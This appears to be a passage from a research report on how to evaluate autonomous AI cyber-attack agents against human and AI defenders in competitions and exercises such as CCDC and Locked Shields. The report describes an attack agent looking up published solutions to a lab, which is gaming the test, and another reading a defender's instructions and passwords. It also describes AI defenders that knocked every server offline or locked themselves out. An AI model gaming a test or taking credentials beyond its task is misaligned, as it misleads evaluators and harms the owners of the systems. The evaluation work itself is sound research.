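The format can still compare versions of an agent. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave some teams' attacking and defending agents a shared summary of likely attack routes. On one machine, these teams won 52.4% of their matches against teams without such guidance, which won 28.6%. On another, they won 55%, against 15% for teams whose two agents each had separate guidance. An evaluator interested only in attack would have to separate its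 contribution to those wins from that of defence.

### What an evaluator could borrow

CCDC's main advantage is that many teams defend the same network at the same time. A test built on the national final would produce ten results in a weekend, each from a different blue team under the same rules. In the earlier formula, this would give one observation for each of ten values of p. The organisers also supply judges, service checks and a dispute procedure, which an evaluator would otherwise have to create.

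Identical networks don't guarantee equally hard matches, however, because human attackers choose where to spend their effort. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude came 10th of 28 in the Western qualifier of February 2025 but was "not targeted as aggressively as the human teams", which may have helped its rank. At the regional final the following month it came sixth of nine. In 2026 the red team may well have given the AI team more than its share of attention, because the team was a novelty and had taunted them in print.

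Some unevenness comes from how many attackers there are and how they are assigned. Qweary recalls an earlier event with 45 blue teams and only 8 to 12 attackers, or about four to six teams for each attacker. The 2026 national final assigned two to four attackers to each blue team, so every team got some attention but faced different opponents. Other unevenness is deliberate. At the Western Regional, the red team's leader could raise or lower the pressure on particular teams. The attackers weren't always trying to win. One told Cal Poly Pomona that the question is always "What are students going to learn?" and described repeating an attack because some teams hadn't worked out how to respond to it.

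An autonomous attack agent would solve much of this problem. Evaluators can start a fresh copy of the same agent against every blue team, with the same instructions, token budget and time limit, which they can't do with human attackers such as Cowen and Anderson. The copies would still behave differently as the matches developed, but no team would get an easier match because its attackers were busy with another team.

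To get that benefit, evaluators would have to keep human attackers off the networks during the test. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the agent had broken in by itself or used access that a professional had left open. By 2026 it had become normal for red teams to mix human attackers and AI. The ten-person red team at the Northeast regional named Claude its "MVP" and reported spending more than $3,000 on it. Evaluators would therefore learn very little from just adding an attack agent to an existing red team.

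Logging would need similar care. At the Western Regional, Qweary ran one copy of the swarm through the sponsored, logged connection and another through a personal account. At a different regional the week before, two attackers bought Claude subscriptions on the spot with their own credit cards. The defenders' use of AI matters just as much. One professional attacker broke into the student teams' routers, took the keys to their Claude accounts and read all their conversations with Claude from the competition. A test would have to record what AI help each team had and stop the attacker from accessing it, unless such theft was meant to be part of the match.

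The simplest arrangement might be an extra session after the ranked competition, in which teams that volunteer defend fresh copies of the network with the agent as the only attacker. The organisers could then keep the main event as a teaching exercise. The results would describe student teams that had just spent two days under attack, and it would be unclear how far they applied to professional analysts.

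Attack-defence contests would need a bigger change, with people only defending and the agent only attacking. Evaluators could then repeat a 15-minute match many times in an afternoon, which no two-day competition allows. But 15 minutes gives human defenders little time to notice an intruder, investigate and respond, and gives the agent no reason to be patient.

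## Locked Shields and other large defence exercises

Governments run bigger contests between live attackers and defenders than the student leagues do. The best known is Locked Shields, an annual exercise held since 2010. Its organiser is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn. Locked Shields has more blue teams than the collegiate national final and much more realistic networks, so it seems well suited to testing an attack agent. Organisers of these exercises already use AI, but mostly to help the participants.

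### How Locked Shields works

According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), every blue team plays a multinational rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia, a fictitious ally under attack. More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in 16 teams in April 2026. Over two days they faced about 8,000 attacks, or roughly 500 per team if 8,000 is the total for all teams.

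Each blue team defends its own copy of the same networks, usually from its home country, and one central red team attacks them all. The networks include power grids, 5G, satellite control and, for the first time in 2026, an election system. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) lists 13 to 21 April for training and familiarisation, before the exercise itself on 22 and 23 April. A separate green team builds and maintains the infrastructure. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019), a general account of such exercises, says that blue teams report technical faults to the green team and may not attack anyone, including the red team.

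Technical defence is only part of a team's work in Locked Shields. *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the ‘Locked Shields 2026’ exercise* (EMAD, 2026), a report by Spain's defence staff, describes a Spanish team of 186 members. Besides the technical section, the team had sections that gathered intelligence, gave legal advice, handled public communication and managed the political side of the scenario. Spain came 12th overall but first in usability, which means keeping systems working for legitimate users during an attack. A good legal section can raise a team's overall rank without stopping any intrusions, so the rank is a poor guide to how hard the team's systems are to break into.

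The industrial equipment is unusually realistic. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, supplied a power-generation system with 69 physical industrial components and 99 virtual machines. In 2026 its staff connected it to CCDCOE's transmission grid, so that when one team's generator failed, the power shortage spread to neighbouring teams. This taught defenders how real grids behave, but the teams' results were no longer fully independent.

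A month before the main event, companies, universities and defence organisations defend a similar environment in the Partners' Run. *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), from USTP, an Austrian university that took part, reports that 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks in the March 2026 edition. Siemens, Ericsson and Telia Estonia each entered a team. The organisers use what they learn from the run to improve the environment for the national teams.

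Cyber Coalition, another large NATO exercise, has no live attacker of this kind. Teams work through injects (scripted events) and look for subtle anomalies in their own virtual systems, according to The Record. The exercise is good practice in investigation and cooperation, but it has no obvious place for an attack agent.

### What AI did in the 2026 exercises

Defence Cyber Marvel, a UK-led exercise with up to 40 blue teams, ran from 9 to 13 February. In *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, Garside describes the AI services that his employer, the software company Elastic, set up for the exercise. Blue teams had an assistant that explained alerts and suggested what to check next, and a tool that grouped related alerts into a probable attack. Red teams had REDRock, a chatbot that could search their playbooks and the known weaknesses of the range. Referees had RefPT, which compared the blue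 teams' reports with the scenario and the scoring criteria.

AI thus advised all three sides, while people carried out the attacks. These services used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old. Elastic logged every request to the model and could trace each one to a team. Such logging would solve a problem that the collegiate Western Regional had a month later.

At the Partners' Run, AI was on the defenders' side. One of the 16 blue teams was the Joint AI Research Team, formed by CCDCOE, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Pihelgas, a member of the team, writes that it uses the exercise to explore how well AI agents can sort alerts, add context to them and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several agents each found the same vulnerability on a different machine at slightly different times. They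 might have found it across the network much sooner if they had shared what they knew.

The long-term goal is to automate the blue team fully. Dijk, Meier and colleagues (2025) had already turned to language models for this purpose in *Next steps in cyber blue team automation*, and Meier describes early prototypes of an AI blue team that could support people or operate alone. In SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025), the exercise director, Dan Ungureanu, spoke of getting "one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team". The research attached to Locked Shields is therefore mainly about defence, and a strong result for the AI team would be little evidence of how well AI attacks.

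The evidence from the main event in April is thinner. Alias Robotics says in *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* that it used its own language models there to run semi-autonomous defence systems, but this is a vendor's account of its own product. A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, that language models were "a massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence. The remark suggests that the organisers took AI attacks seriously, but it is general and does not describe what the red team did.

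AI came closest to attacking at Crossed Swords, which CCDCOE held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) described the exercise as training for the specialists who form the Locked Shields red teams. More than 250 people from over 40 countries attended in 2026, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). They used OpenAI's Daybreak programme to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight, according to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the agents as part of the training for offensive operations.

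This was a clear change from the year before, when AI at Crossed Swords only advised. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the exercise's directors, describes an experiment in which military planners worked first without AI and then with it, using openly available models on a small server. The models produced in seconds what would otherwise have taken hours to compile, but it took an expert to spot errors and gaps. Since every planner used AI second, any improvement in the plans may have come partly from having already done the task once.

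The 2026 agents were tools used by trainees who were learning to build them. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also stresses that humans stayed in charge, so any attacks were directed by humans rather than autonomous. Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion gives a success rate or describes a blue team that the agents had to beat.

| Exercise in 2026 | Reported role of AI | Attack, defence or advice |
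|---|---|---|
| Defence Cyber Marvel, February | Chatbots and alert analysis for blue teams, red teams and referees | Advice |
| Partners' Run, March | Agents sorting and explaining alerts for one blue team | Defence, with people |
| Locked Shields, April | Semi-autonomous defence, according to its vendor | Defence |
| Crossed Swords, November | Agents that participants built for cyber operations | Attack at least in part, under human direction |

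### Comparing AI-written plans with those of 17 blue teams

An exercise can also produce useful research when no AI takes part. Before the attacks at Locked Shields 2025, each of the 17 blue teams had to plan its defence from the same scenario, orders and rules of engagement. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi, February 2026) compares those plans with plans written by an AI agent. Sarjakivi knew the task first-hand, having led the winning Finnish team in 2022.

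The study focused on two decisions a defence leader must make early: which systems and capabilities to protect first, and how to divide people and other resources among them. It concluded that a suitably designed agent with carefully chosen background material could speed up planning considerably. People would still need to work with it, because real operating environments are too complicated for an agent to handle alone.

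The study is valuable as a model because it had 17 expert answers to one problem, which an evaluator would struggle to commission but the exercise produced routinely. But a comparison of documents can't show whether a network would have withstood attack if a team had followed the AI's plan. Another limitation is that Sarjakivi's agent advised defenders. An attacker can't be tested as easily, because an attack has to run against a target.

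### The case for adding an attack agent

The main advantage of these exercises is the number of teams. A test built on Locked Shields could give 16 results in two days, and one built on Defence Cyber Marvel could give up to 40, compared with ten at the 2026 collegiate final. Many of the defenders are professionals, so there would be less doubt than with students about whether the results apply to real security teams.

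The networks are also better than most evaluators could afford to build. SecurityWeek reports that 450 planners and developers worked on the 2025 edition, which had more than 8,000 systems to protect. An agent at Locked Shields would have to navigate far more machines, some of which control physical equipment, than in AISI's Zero Energy range, while people tried to stop it.

### Where training and measurement conflict

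Defence Cyber Marvel shows how training aims can distort a measurement. Elastic's endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for malicious activity, can normally block attacks by itself, but for most of the exercise the organisers let it only raise alerts. They also switched off its scanning of computer memory because, Garside writes, this would have found most of the attackers' hidden tools. Blue teams could use the product fully only towards the end, once the red teams had a strong foothold. Red teams soon complained in the exercise's chat about the access they had lost.

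This was sensible for training, because a blue team learns little about investigation if its software stops every attack in the first hour, and the attackers need practice too. It would be a serious flaw in a test of an attack agent, because the organisers had removed a defence that many firms have and that might have decided the outcome. An agent's win rate from the first four days could be much higher than its rate against the same teams with the same software fully on. Garside works for the company that sells the product, so his view of its strength deserves some caution, but the red teams' complaints suggest that the setting mattered.

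Locked Shields has a similar bias towards letting attacks succeed. Tim Conway, who leads industrial-control training at the SANS Institute, says defenders should learn "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". An evaluator, though, wants to know how often the attack succeeds. A team that lets an intruder stay on one server to keep the power running may be doing what its instructors want, but the evaluator records a win for the agent.

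An autonomous agent could also make the exercise unfair. The organisers rank the teams, so the red team has to give each of them much the same attacks. Copies of the agent would start out the same, but one might quickly get into Spain's network while another spent a day failing to get into Latvia's. An evaluator would want to keep that variation, but the Spanish team could reasonably object to losing points over it. The organisers could make the agent follow the red team's fixed campaign instead, but that would mostly test how well it carried out someone else's plan.

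The teams are hard to treat as a sample of any population. Singapore shared a team with Germany in 2025 and with Latvia in 2026, while France joined Poland and then Sweden. NATO's own experts joined Norway and Iceland, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland in world’s largest live-fire cyber* (2026). These partnerships serve the exercise's purpose of getting allies used to working together. But a team assembled for one event may coordinate worse than a permanent security team, or better, since few companies could put 186 people on an incident. Ungureanu warned that scores don't directly represent a country's readiness, partly because "teams differ in composition and goals each year".

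Secrecy would make it harder to publish what an evaluator needs. The organisers' announcement, CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025), names only the three highest-scoring teams. Most national participants are military, and their governments may not want a public record of how quickly an AI model got past their teams, even under code names. The developer might also hesitate to show people from 41 nations what the model can do with the safeguards off.

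Evaluators would also have to wait about five months to test a model released in November, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, at the next Locked Shields if it takes place in April again. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release two more models before the test began. Defence Cyber Marvel, the Partners' Run and Crossed Swords take place on other dates, but their teams and rules differ too much for evaluators to combine the results into one series.

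### A separate lane, or the same range afterwards

The organisers could avoid most of these conflicts by setting up extra copies of the network outside the ranking, cut off from the shared power grid, with the attack agent as the only attacker. The evaluator could then decide which defensive tools to switch on, and no ranked team would lose points because of an unlucky match.

The Partners' Run is probably the best place to try this. Its organisers already treat it partly as a test, and the companies that enter have less to keep secret than national armies and are more like the firms an evaluator worries about. A lane wouldn't need a team's legal or communications sections, but it would need defenders whom no other team was using. Each lane would give only one match, so four or five would make a useful pilot, though they would add to the already heavy work of preparation.

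Crossed Swords could host a smaller version. Its participants already build agents, and in 2025 the exercise also included threat hunters (analysts who search a network for hidden intruders) and forensic specialists, according to Dall and Hladky. Testing the trainees' agents against those specialists would suit the purpose of Crossed Swords better than that of Locked Shields. The test would measure agents that people had built in a few days and were still directing, so the results would be closer to what a hurried criminal group might do than to a model's full ability.

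Evaluators could also reuse the range after the event, on a date that suits a new model. Reuse has become more practical as exercises move out of dedicated server rooms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplied more than half of the virtual machines at Locked Shields 2026. For Defence Cyber Marvel, Elastic defined every team's monitoring setup in code, and in a rehearsal it typically connected 6,000 machines within 20 minutes of deployment. The physical industrial equipment would be much harder to bring back, so a reused range would probably be less realistic.

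Returning teams would know the network well, which could make them stronger opponents than they were in April. Fresh teams would avoid that problem but would need their own familiarisation days. Evaluators would also have to keep the agent away from the red team's notes. REDRock could look up known weaknesses in its range, and an agent with the same access would have a much easier task than a real intruder.

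Recordings of the exercise are cheaper still. Pihelgas recommends reusing them for research because they capture real decisions under pressure. Recorded defenders can't react to a new attacker, but evaluators could use the logs to measure how long professional teams took to notice an intruder and cut off its access, then compare those times with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. They would have to request the data in advance, since Elastic's system at Defence Cyber Marvel deleted the blue teams' logs after ten days.

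## Scripted defence, free play and AI stand-ins

Evaluators have several options between the extremes of recorded defenders and the live teams of Locked Shields. The options differ mainly in how much the defence can respond to the attacker, and a more responsive defence is usually harder to repeat.

### One stolen password, six kinds of defence

In a hypothetical case, an attack agent has stolen an administrator's password at an insurance company. At 01:30 it uses the password to log in to a backup server, looking for the customer database, which is on another server.

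With fixed hardening, specialists strengthen the network before the match and then leave. If they restricted administrator logins to two office computers, the agent fails to log in and has to find another way. Otherwise, it can work undisturbed until morning.

A timed script makes changes at set times, such as replacing every administrator password at 02:00. An agent that logged in at 01:30 would then lose the account after half an hour, even if it had done nothing suspicious since, while one that stole the new password at 02:05 could use it for the rest of the night.

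Automated rules respond to events. For example, a rule might end any administrator session that starts between 20:00 and 06:00. An agent that logs in during those hours loses its connection within a minute, logs in again and loses it again. The password keeps working because no rule changes it. Timed scripts and automated rules are both scripted defence because someone has fixed the defender's actions in advance.

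People can also defend by following a branching playbook, a set of written instructions with conditions. In this case the analyst must phone the administrator, disable the account if nobody answers within ten minutes, and isolate any other machine where the account has appeared. The agent keeps its access while the analyst waits for an answer, and for much longer if the analyst misreads the log and takes the wrong branch.

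In free play, the blue team chooses its own actions within the rules. One team might disable the account immediately, while another watches the agent for an hour to find out what else it controls.

An AI defender agent reads alerts and, like the attack agent, acts through software tools. It might isolate the backup server within two minutes, or decide that the login was routine maintenance. Its instructions can give it almost as much freedom as a human team has, or hardly more than a rule allows. An AI defender that takes the place of people in a test is called an AI stand-in.

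| Defence | What can change the response | What evaluators can repeat exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardening | Nothing | The whole defence |
| Timed script | The clock | The actions and their times |
| Automated rules | Events listed in advance | The rules, though alerts may arrive at slightly different times |
| Branching playbook | Listed events, as an analyst understands them | The written instructions |
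| Free play | Anything the team notices | The starting network and the rules of engagement |
| AI defender | Anything in the data it receives | The model, instructions and tools, while the model remains available |

Results can vary widely between matches even when the defence is exactly the same. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, restored a 37-machine network from a saved copy before each two-hour match between an automated attacker and a software defender. In one set of matches, the standard deviation of one trained defender's results was still about three-quarters of the average. The attacking tool chose its route partly at random, and an AI attack agent is likely to vary at least as much.

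In purple-team exercises, the two sides cooperate. After the night login, the agent's operator and the blue team would work out together why no alert had appeared. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* (2025) gives guidance on such sessions for financial firms, which hold them after an unannounced test. Under this guidance, the blue team is fully aware of the attackers' activities and may cooperate with them as they work, so an agent's success rate would mean little. Evaluators could still hold a session before a series of matches, to check that the monitoring tools raise the alerts that blue teams will depend on.

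### AI defenders on four networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker in these comparisons was Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when the study appeared in April. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

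Two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, came from an open-source platform. Matches there lasted an hour, and the agent scored by capturing flags. The other two were commercial training ranges. One represented a company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 between them. On these, the agent's score was the number of machines it fully controlled.

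| Network and defence | Attacker's score, undefended | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company range | 11 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Healthcare and government range | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

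Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the results as a fall in attacker success to 0–55%. That range fits Opus 4.6's best defence on each network but leaves out the weaker defences, some of which made no difference. The 55% apparently represents 6 machines instead of 11. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) later restated the result as a fall *by* 0–55%, which can't be right because several defences reduced the attacker's score to zero.

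The table covers 20 defended sessions, one for each combination of network, arrangement and model, so chance could explain some of the differences. On the company range, the attacker also controlled just 6 machines in an earlier undefended session, during which some workstations crashed. On the healthcare and government range, the undefended agent needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take everything. The researchers ended both defended matches in under seven hours, after the agent stopped making progress. In an undefended session of just over four hours, it had taken 3 machines, so it is fairer to compare the defended result of 0 with 3 than with 16.

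The study can't show that AI defenders behave like people, because no people defended these networks. The AI defenders also did some things quite unlike a human team. On the 30-machine network, those that covered every machine won by making all the servers unreachable. The study's scoring, unlike the collegiate competition's, did not penalise this. On the training ranges, the defenders had a full map, the administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. One alias2-mini defender ran 66 agents in parallel, then locked itself out after four hours by changing its own login settings.

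The attacker was told to be stealthy, but its network scans and password guessing were so easy to notice that the researchers think their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect intruders.

When defending the company range, Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but left the monitoring system's factory passwords in place, and the attacker read the new passwords in that system's logs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare this to the oversights of human blue teams. People do make such mistakes, but one example can't show whether AI defenders make them as often or in the same circumstances.

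The follow-up by Balassone and colleagues added 20 matches on the two training ranges, again with Opus 4.6 attacking. The attacker won all ten matches on the company range and none of the ten on the other, whichever model defended. The defending model affected only how much damage the attacker did on the company range, where Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 machines when defending and alias2-mini lost 9.8.

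Changing default passwords before the attack mattered more than detecting it. In the match with the fastest detection, 8 minutes after the attacker's first action, the defender still lost all 12 machines. The successful AI defenders therefore resembled specialists who harden a network beforehand more than analysts who catch intruders during an attack. A test against them may be poor evidence of whether an agent could get past analysts on duty.

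### Repeatability against realism

The main argument for scripted defence is that every attacker faces the same opponent. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to testing defences. They ran one scripted attack before and after a change to a network to see whether the change would disrupt it. They excluded attackers that adapt, so that any difference would come from the change. An evaluator comparing two attack agents has to hold the defence constant instead.

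A consistent defence can still be unrealistic. Nyberg and colleagues tested a rule-based defender that blocked the attacker effectively but acted on every alert. On a network with simulated staff, it caused about ten times as much disruption as the five human operators who tried the same task. Few firms would keep using such a defence, so an agent that failed against it might do much better against a real company.

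The more serious objection is that an attacker may exploit a script's predictability. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested a case close to the invented one, in which the attacker held a stolen administrator password. Each time the attacker reached the server that manages the network's accounts, the fixed rules ended the session but did nothing about the password, so the attacker got back in all three times. A language model with a record of earlier responses isolated the server after the second intrusion and recommended changing the password, and the third attempt failed.

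That attacker was an automated tool that just tried again. An AI agent might work out the rule and plan around it, for example by doing everything it needs within the minute before the connection drops. Boboila and colleagues didn't study attackers that adapt to the defence, so their results don't show how much an agent would gain this way. They also found that the rules alone fully contained attacks with unmistakable signs. Predictability matters most when the scripted response leaves the attacker a way back in.

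Agents may also find the script. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges study, one agent looked up published solutions to a training lab, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its 19 flags. Another read the AI defender's instructions, including passwords, on a machine it shared with the defender. Organisers would need to keep their scripts secret and off the range. They could also write thirty versions with different timings and responses, then run every model against the same thirty, which would keep the comparison fair while making any single response hard to predict.

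Free play with people avoids these problems, and only it directly shows what people would do. But blue teams differ, which makes agents hard to compare, and a match can't be repeated because even the same team would now know what happened. Scripts are consistent, so they are probably the better choice for ranking two models released a few weeks apart. But if no firm defends itself the way a script does, that consistency is little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed against real firms.

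AI stand-ins seem to offer a compromise because they adapt and cost little. In the hour-long matches, a single Opus 4.6 agent defended all 30 machines for $1.31. Boboila and colleagues estimate that their language-model defender would cost about $1,000 a year to run continuously with Sonnet 4.6.

AI stand-ins are not a stable opponent, because their behaviour depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Evaluators who upgrade that software in effect change the blue team. When Boboila and colleagues fed raw logs to a small, older model, it proposed 469 actions, 313 of which would have cut off the defender's own machine. When software first condensed the logs into a short report, the same model proposed four actions, all correct.

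New models cause a similar problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in attackers and defenders drawing on the same advances, because the test should then stay difficult as models improve. Their study used only one attacking model, so it doesn't test this. If they are right, the score also becomes harder to interpret. An attacker's win rate that stays at 40% for a year could mean that nothing has changed, or that both sides have become much more capable, which would be alarming for a firm that still relies on human analysts.

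Evaluators could keep one old defender as a fixed reference. This is easiest with a model whose weights they can download, because a company may withdraw a model that it hosts. The rest of the test also has to remain available. Hack The Box, for example, has discontinued the service that hosted the 23 matches between AI teams described earlier. A reference defender would also become too weak to separate the best attackers, as undefended ranges did, and evaluators would have to replace it. They could run both defenders for a while to link the old and new scores.

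### Combining people with automation

Evaluators can combine these options by giving analysts a common playbook but letting them depart from it at marked points. The analysts log each decision, its time and the reason. In the invented case, the playbook might let them choose between disabling the administrator's account immediately and watching it first. If 12 of 20 analysts disable it immediately and 8 watch, an automated version can make the same choices in the same proportions, with delays drawn from the recorded ones. The automated version would imitate only the decisions that the playbook's designers had marked, but it would take far less of people's time.

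Another design replays the logged responses of a human team. Suppose that in the recorded match the analysts disabled the stolen account at 02:10 and isolated the backup server at 02:25. A new agent logs in at 01:30 with the same password, but by 02:10 it has switched to a second account and moved to a file server. The replay disables an account the agent no longer needs and then isolates a server the agent has already left. Real analysts might have followed it to the file server, or caught it sooner because the second account set off another alert.

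A recorded defence shows how a team responded to one sequence of events. Once the new agent does something visible that the recorded attacker didn't do, or fails to do something the team reacted to, the later responses are no longer evidence of what that team would have done. The replay may leave the agent alone when the team would have responded, or happen to cut it off when no analyst would have had a reason to act. Frydman and colleagues could reuse their recorded attack because it was a script that didn't react to the defence. AI agents rarely take the same route twice, so a replayed defence would probably stop being valid early in most matches.

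Evaluators could replay the recording only up to that point and then hand over to a live analyst or an AI stand-in. If they saved copies of the network during the replay, several analysts could take over from the same moment. This would take less of the analysts' time than a whole night's match and would show how several people respond to the same situation. But each analyst would need a briefing on what had happened so far, and might be more suspicious than someone who had sat through four quiet hours.

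A third approach is to run many matches against AI stand-ins and correct the result with a few human ones. The method comes from research on surveys and behavioural experiments, where language models simulate the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls it statistical calibration. For matches, the formula would be:

corrected win rate = A + (h − a)

Here A is the agent's win rate over all its automated matches. In a smaller set of paired matches with the same network, rules and time limit, h is its win rate against people and a is its win rate against stand-ins. The difference h − a estimates the error from using stand-ins instead of people.

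Suppose the agent wins 120 of 200 automated matches, so A is 60%. In ten matched pairs, it wins five times against stand-ins and three times against people. The correction is 30% − 50%, or −20 points, and the corrected win rate is 40%. A different outcome in one human match would move that rate by 10 points. The 200 automated matches make A precise, but the correction is still imprecise because it comes from only ten pairs. The method helps most when people and stand-ins tend to win and lose under the same conditions, because the difference between them is then fairly steady.

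*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to experiments in which groups make decisions, matching human and simulated groups by task and treatment. These experiments are closer to a blue team's work than surveys are, but the groups weren't defending a network against an opponent who responded to them.

A corrected average also doesn't mean that a stand-in acts like an analyst. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) warns that calibration doesn't remove the need for human data or validate the simulation of individual behaviour. A stand-in that isolates machines at random could have the same win rate as a careful team, but testing with it wouldn't show whether the team needs faster approval to disable accounts.

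To check whether stand-ins behave like human defenders, evaluators have to compare their decisions as well as their scores. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people and automated defenders face the same trained attacker on a simplified six-node network. The experiment tests for human habits that the automated defenders may lack, such as returning to a choice that has just worked and avoiding one that has failed. In a full match, evaluators could compare how long people and stand-ins take to open an alert, which alerts they dismiss and how often they isolate a healthy machine.

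Such checks would soon be out of date. Stand-ins might perform much like people against a noisy attacker like Opus 4.6, because both would notice thousands of failed logins, but very differently against a stealthier agent that leaves only faint traces. A correction worked out with one attack agent may therefore be wrong for the next. To rank two agents this way, evaluators would need to test both against human defenders, and repeat those tests whenever they replaced the stand-in.

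## How much defender skill varies and what this does to results

Network defenders vary in skill at least as much as the software that might replace them, so a test of an attack agent needs some measure of how skilled the defenders were. Job titles and years of experience are the easiest measures to collect, but they are poor indicators of skill.

### What defender skill consists of

In the invented insurance company, an attack agent logs in to a backup server at 01:30 with a stolen administrator's password. An analyst with enough individual knowledge recognises that such a login often comes before data theft. If she is also familiar with this network, she knows that the nightly backup finished at midnight and no administrator has any reason to be there.

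A defender who notices a suspicious login may still fail to stop the agent. Teamwork and leadership determine whether she can reach the colleague who controls the accounts, and whether anyone on duty has the authority to disable one. Depending on her tools, she may be able to search a month of logins in seconds or have to check each server by hand. An AI assistant may summarize the intrusion correctly in a minute, or it may confidently mislabel the login as routine maintenance.

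A weakness in one part of the defence can cancel a strength in another. An expert who identifies the intruder in two minutes but then waits an hour for permission to act is no faster than a novice who needs an hour to identify the intruder but is allowed to act at once.

Experienced analysts usually know both security in general and their own network, so the effects of the two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, separated them by giving people with and without security knowledge a simplified monitoring system for a small, unfamiliar network. Participants judged individual events and then decided whether a sequence of events was an attack. Those with security knowledge found more of the malicious events and raised fewer false alarms. Their knowledge helped less with judging whole sequences,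 which also requires knowing what is normal on that network.

Professional defenders who arrive at a purpose-built range on the day of a test have their general knowledge, but they don't know its network as well as the systems they have worked on for years. An AI agent would therefore probably win more often than it would against the same people at work, unless the organisers gave them time to learn the network.

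### Five people and two attackers

Nyberg and colleagues provide a rare set of individual scores from five people who tried the same task as the software defenders. All five had experience in log analysis. Each worked alone, with one monitoring dashboard and a form that let them either switch off a machine or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. This setup removed most differences in teamwork and tools, so the scores mainly reflect individual judgement.

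The automated attacker had two policies. Under the Guided policy, it ignored machines that were off the fastest route to the payroll server. Under the Exploratory policy, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available. Defenders were scored by penalties, so lower was better. Penalties built up while the attacker controlled a machine and while the defender kept one switched off or isolated.

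| Defender | Attacker's policy | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Guided | 1,568 | 804 | 2,372 |
| Person B | Guided | 2,462 | 1,035 | 3,497 |
| Person C | Guided | 2,393 | 606 | 2,999 |
| Nobody (average) | Guided | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Person D | Exploratory | 2,058 | 1,075 | 3,133 |
| Person E | Exploratory | 1,554 | 1,063 | 2,617 |
| Nobody (average) | Exploratory | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |

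Against the Guided attacker, person A prevented about 1,300 points of damage and caused 804 points of disruption to the network. Person B caused more disruption than A and prevented only about 420 points of damage, so the company would have been better off with nobody on duty. Person C also left the company slightly worse off than having no defender.

Each person played only one match, so luck could explain the whole gap between A and B. The most successful software defender was the same program every time, yet its total cost against the Guided attacker had a standard deviation of 694 points when the network had simulated staff. The standard deviation among the three people was smaller, at 564 points.

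The attacker's policy had a much clearer effect and was the most significant influence on the results of every software defender. People's average total was nearly the same under both policies, but a defender that did nothing lost almost four times as many points against the Exploratory attacker. Having a person on duty improved the total by about 8,000 points against that attacker and made no difference against the Guided one. An evaluator who tested defenders against only one of these attackers would get a very misleading idea of what they could do against the other.

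### Teamwork, and why it is hard to measure

Most blue teams have several members, so individual scores measure only part of a team's skill. *Live Fire Exercise* (Geers) describes Baltic Cyber Shield, a May 2010 forerunner of Locked Shields in which six blue teams spent two days defending simulated power companies against 20 attackers. Researchers compared six ways of assessing the teams, including automatic service checks, analysis of intrusion logs, observers' reports and surveys. They concluded that technical measurements had to be combined with observation of how people worked. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) reports that teams whose communication broke down failed to report incidents or share updates in time, which lowered their scores for analysing and reporting incidents.

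A log can show that a team disabled an account 50 minutes after an alert, but not why it took that long. The analyst may have needed the time to understand the alert, or she may have understood it at once but been unable to find her manager to approve the action. The firm would fix the first problem with training and the second with a new approval rule. An evaluator would also want to know the cause of the delay before applying the result to other firms.

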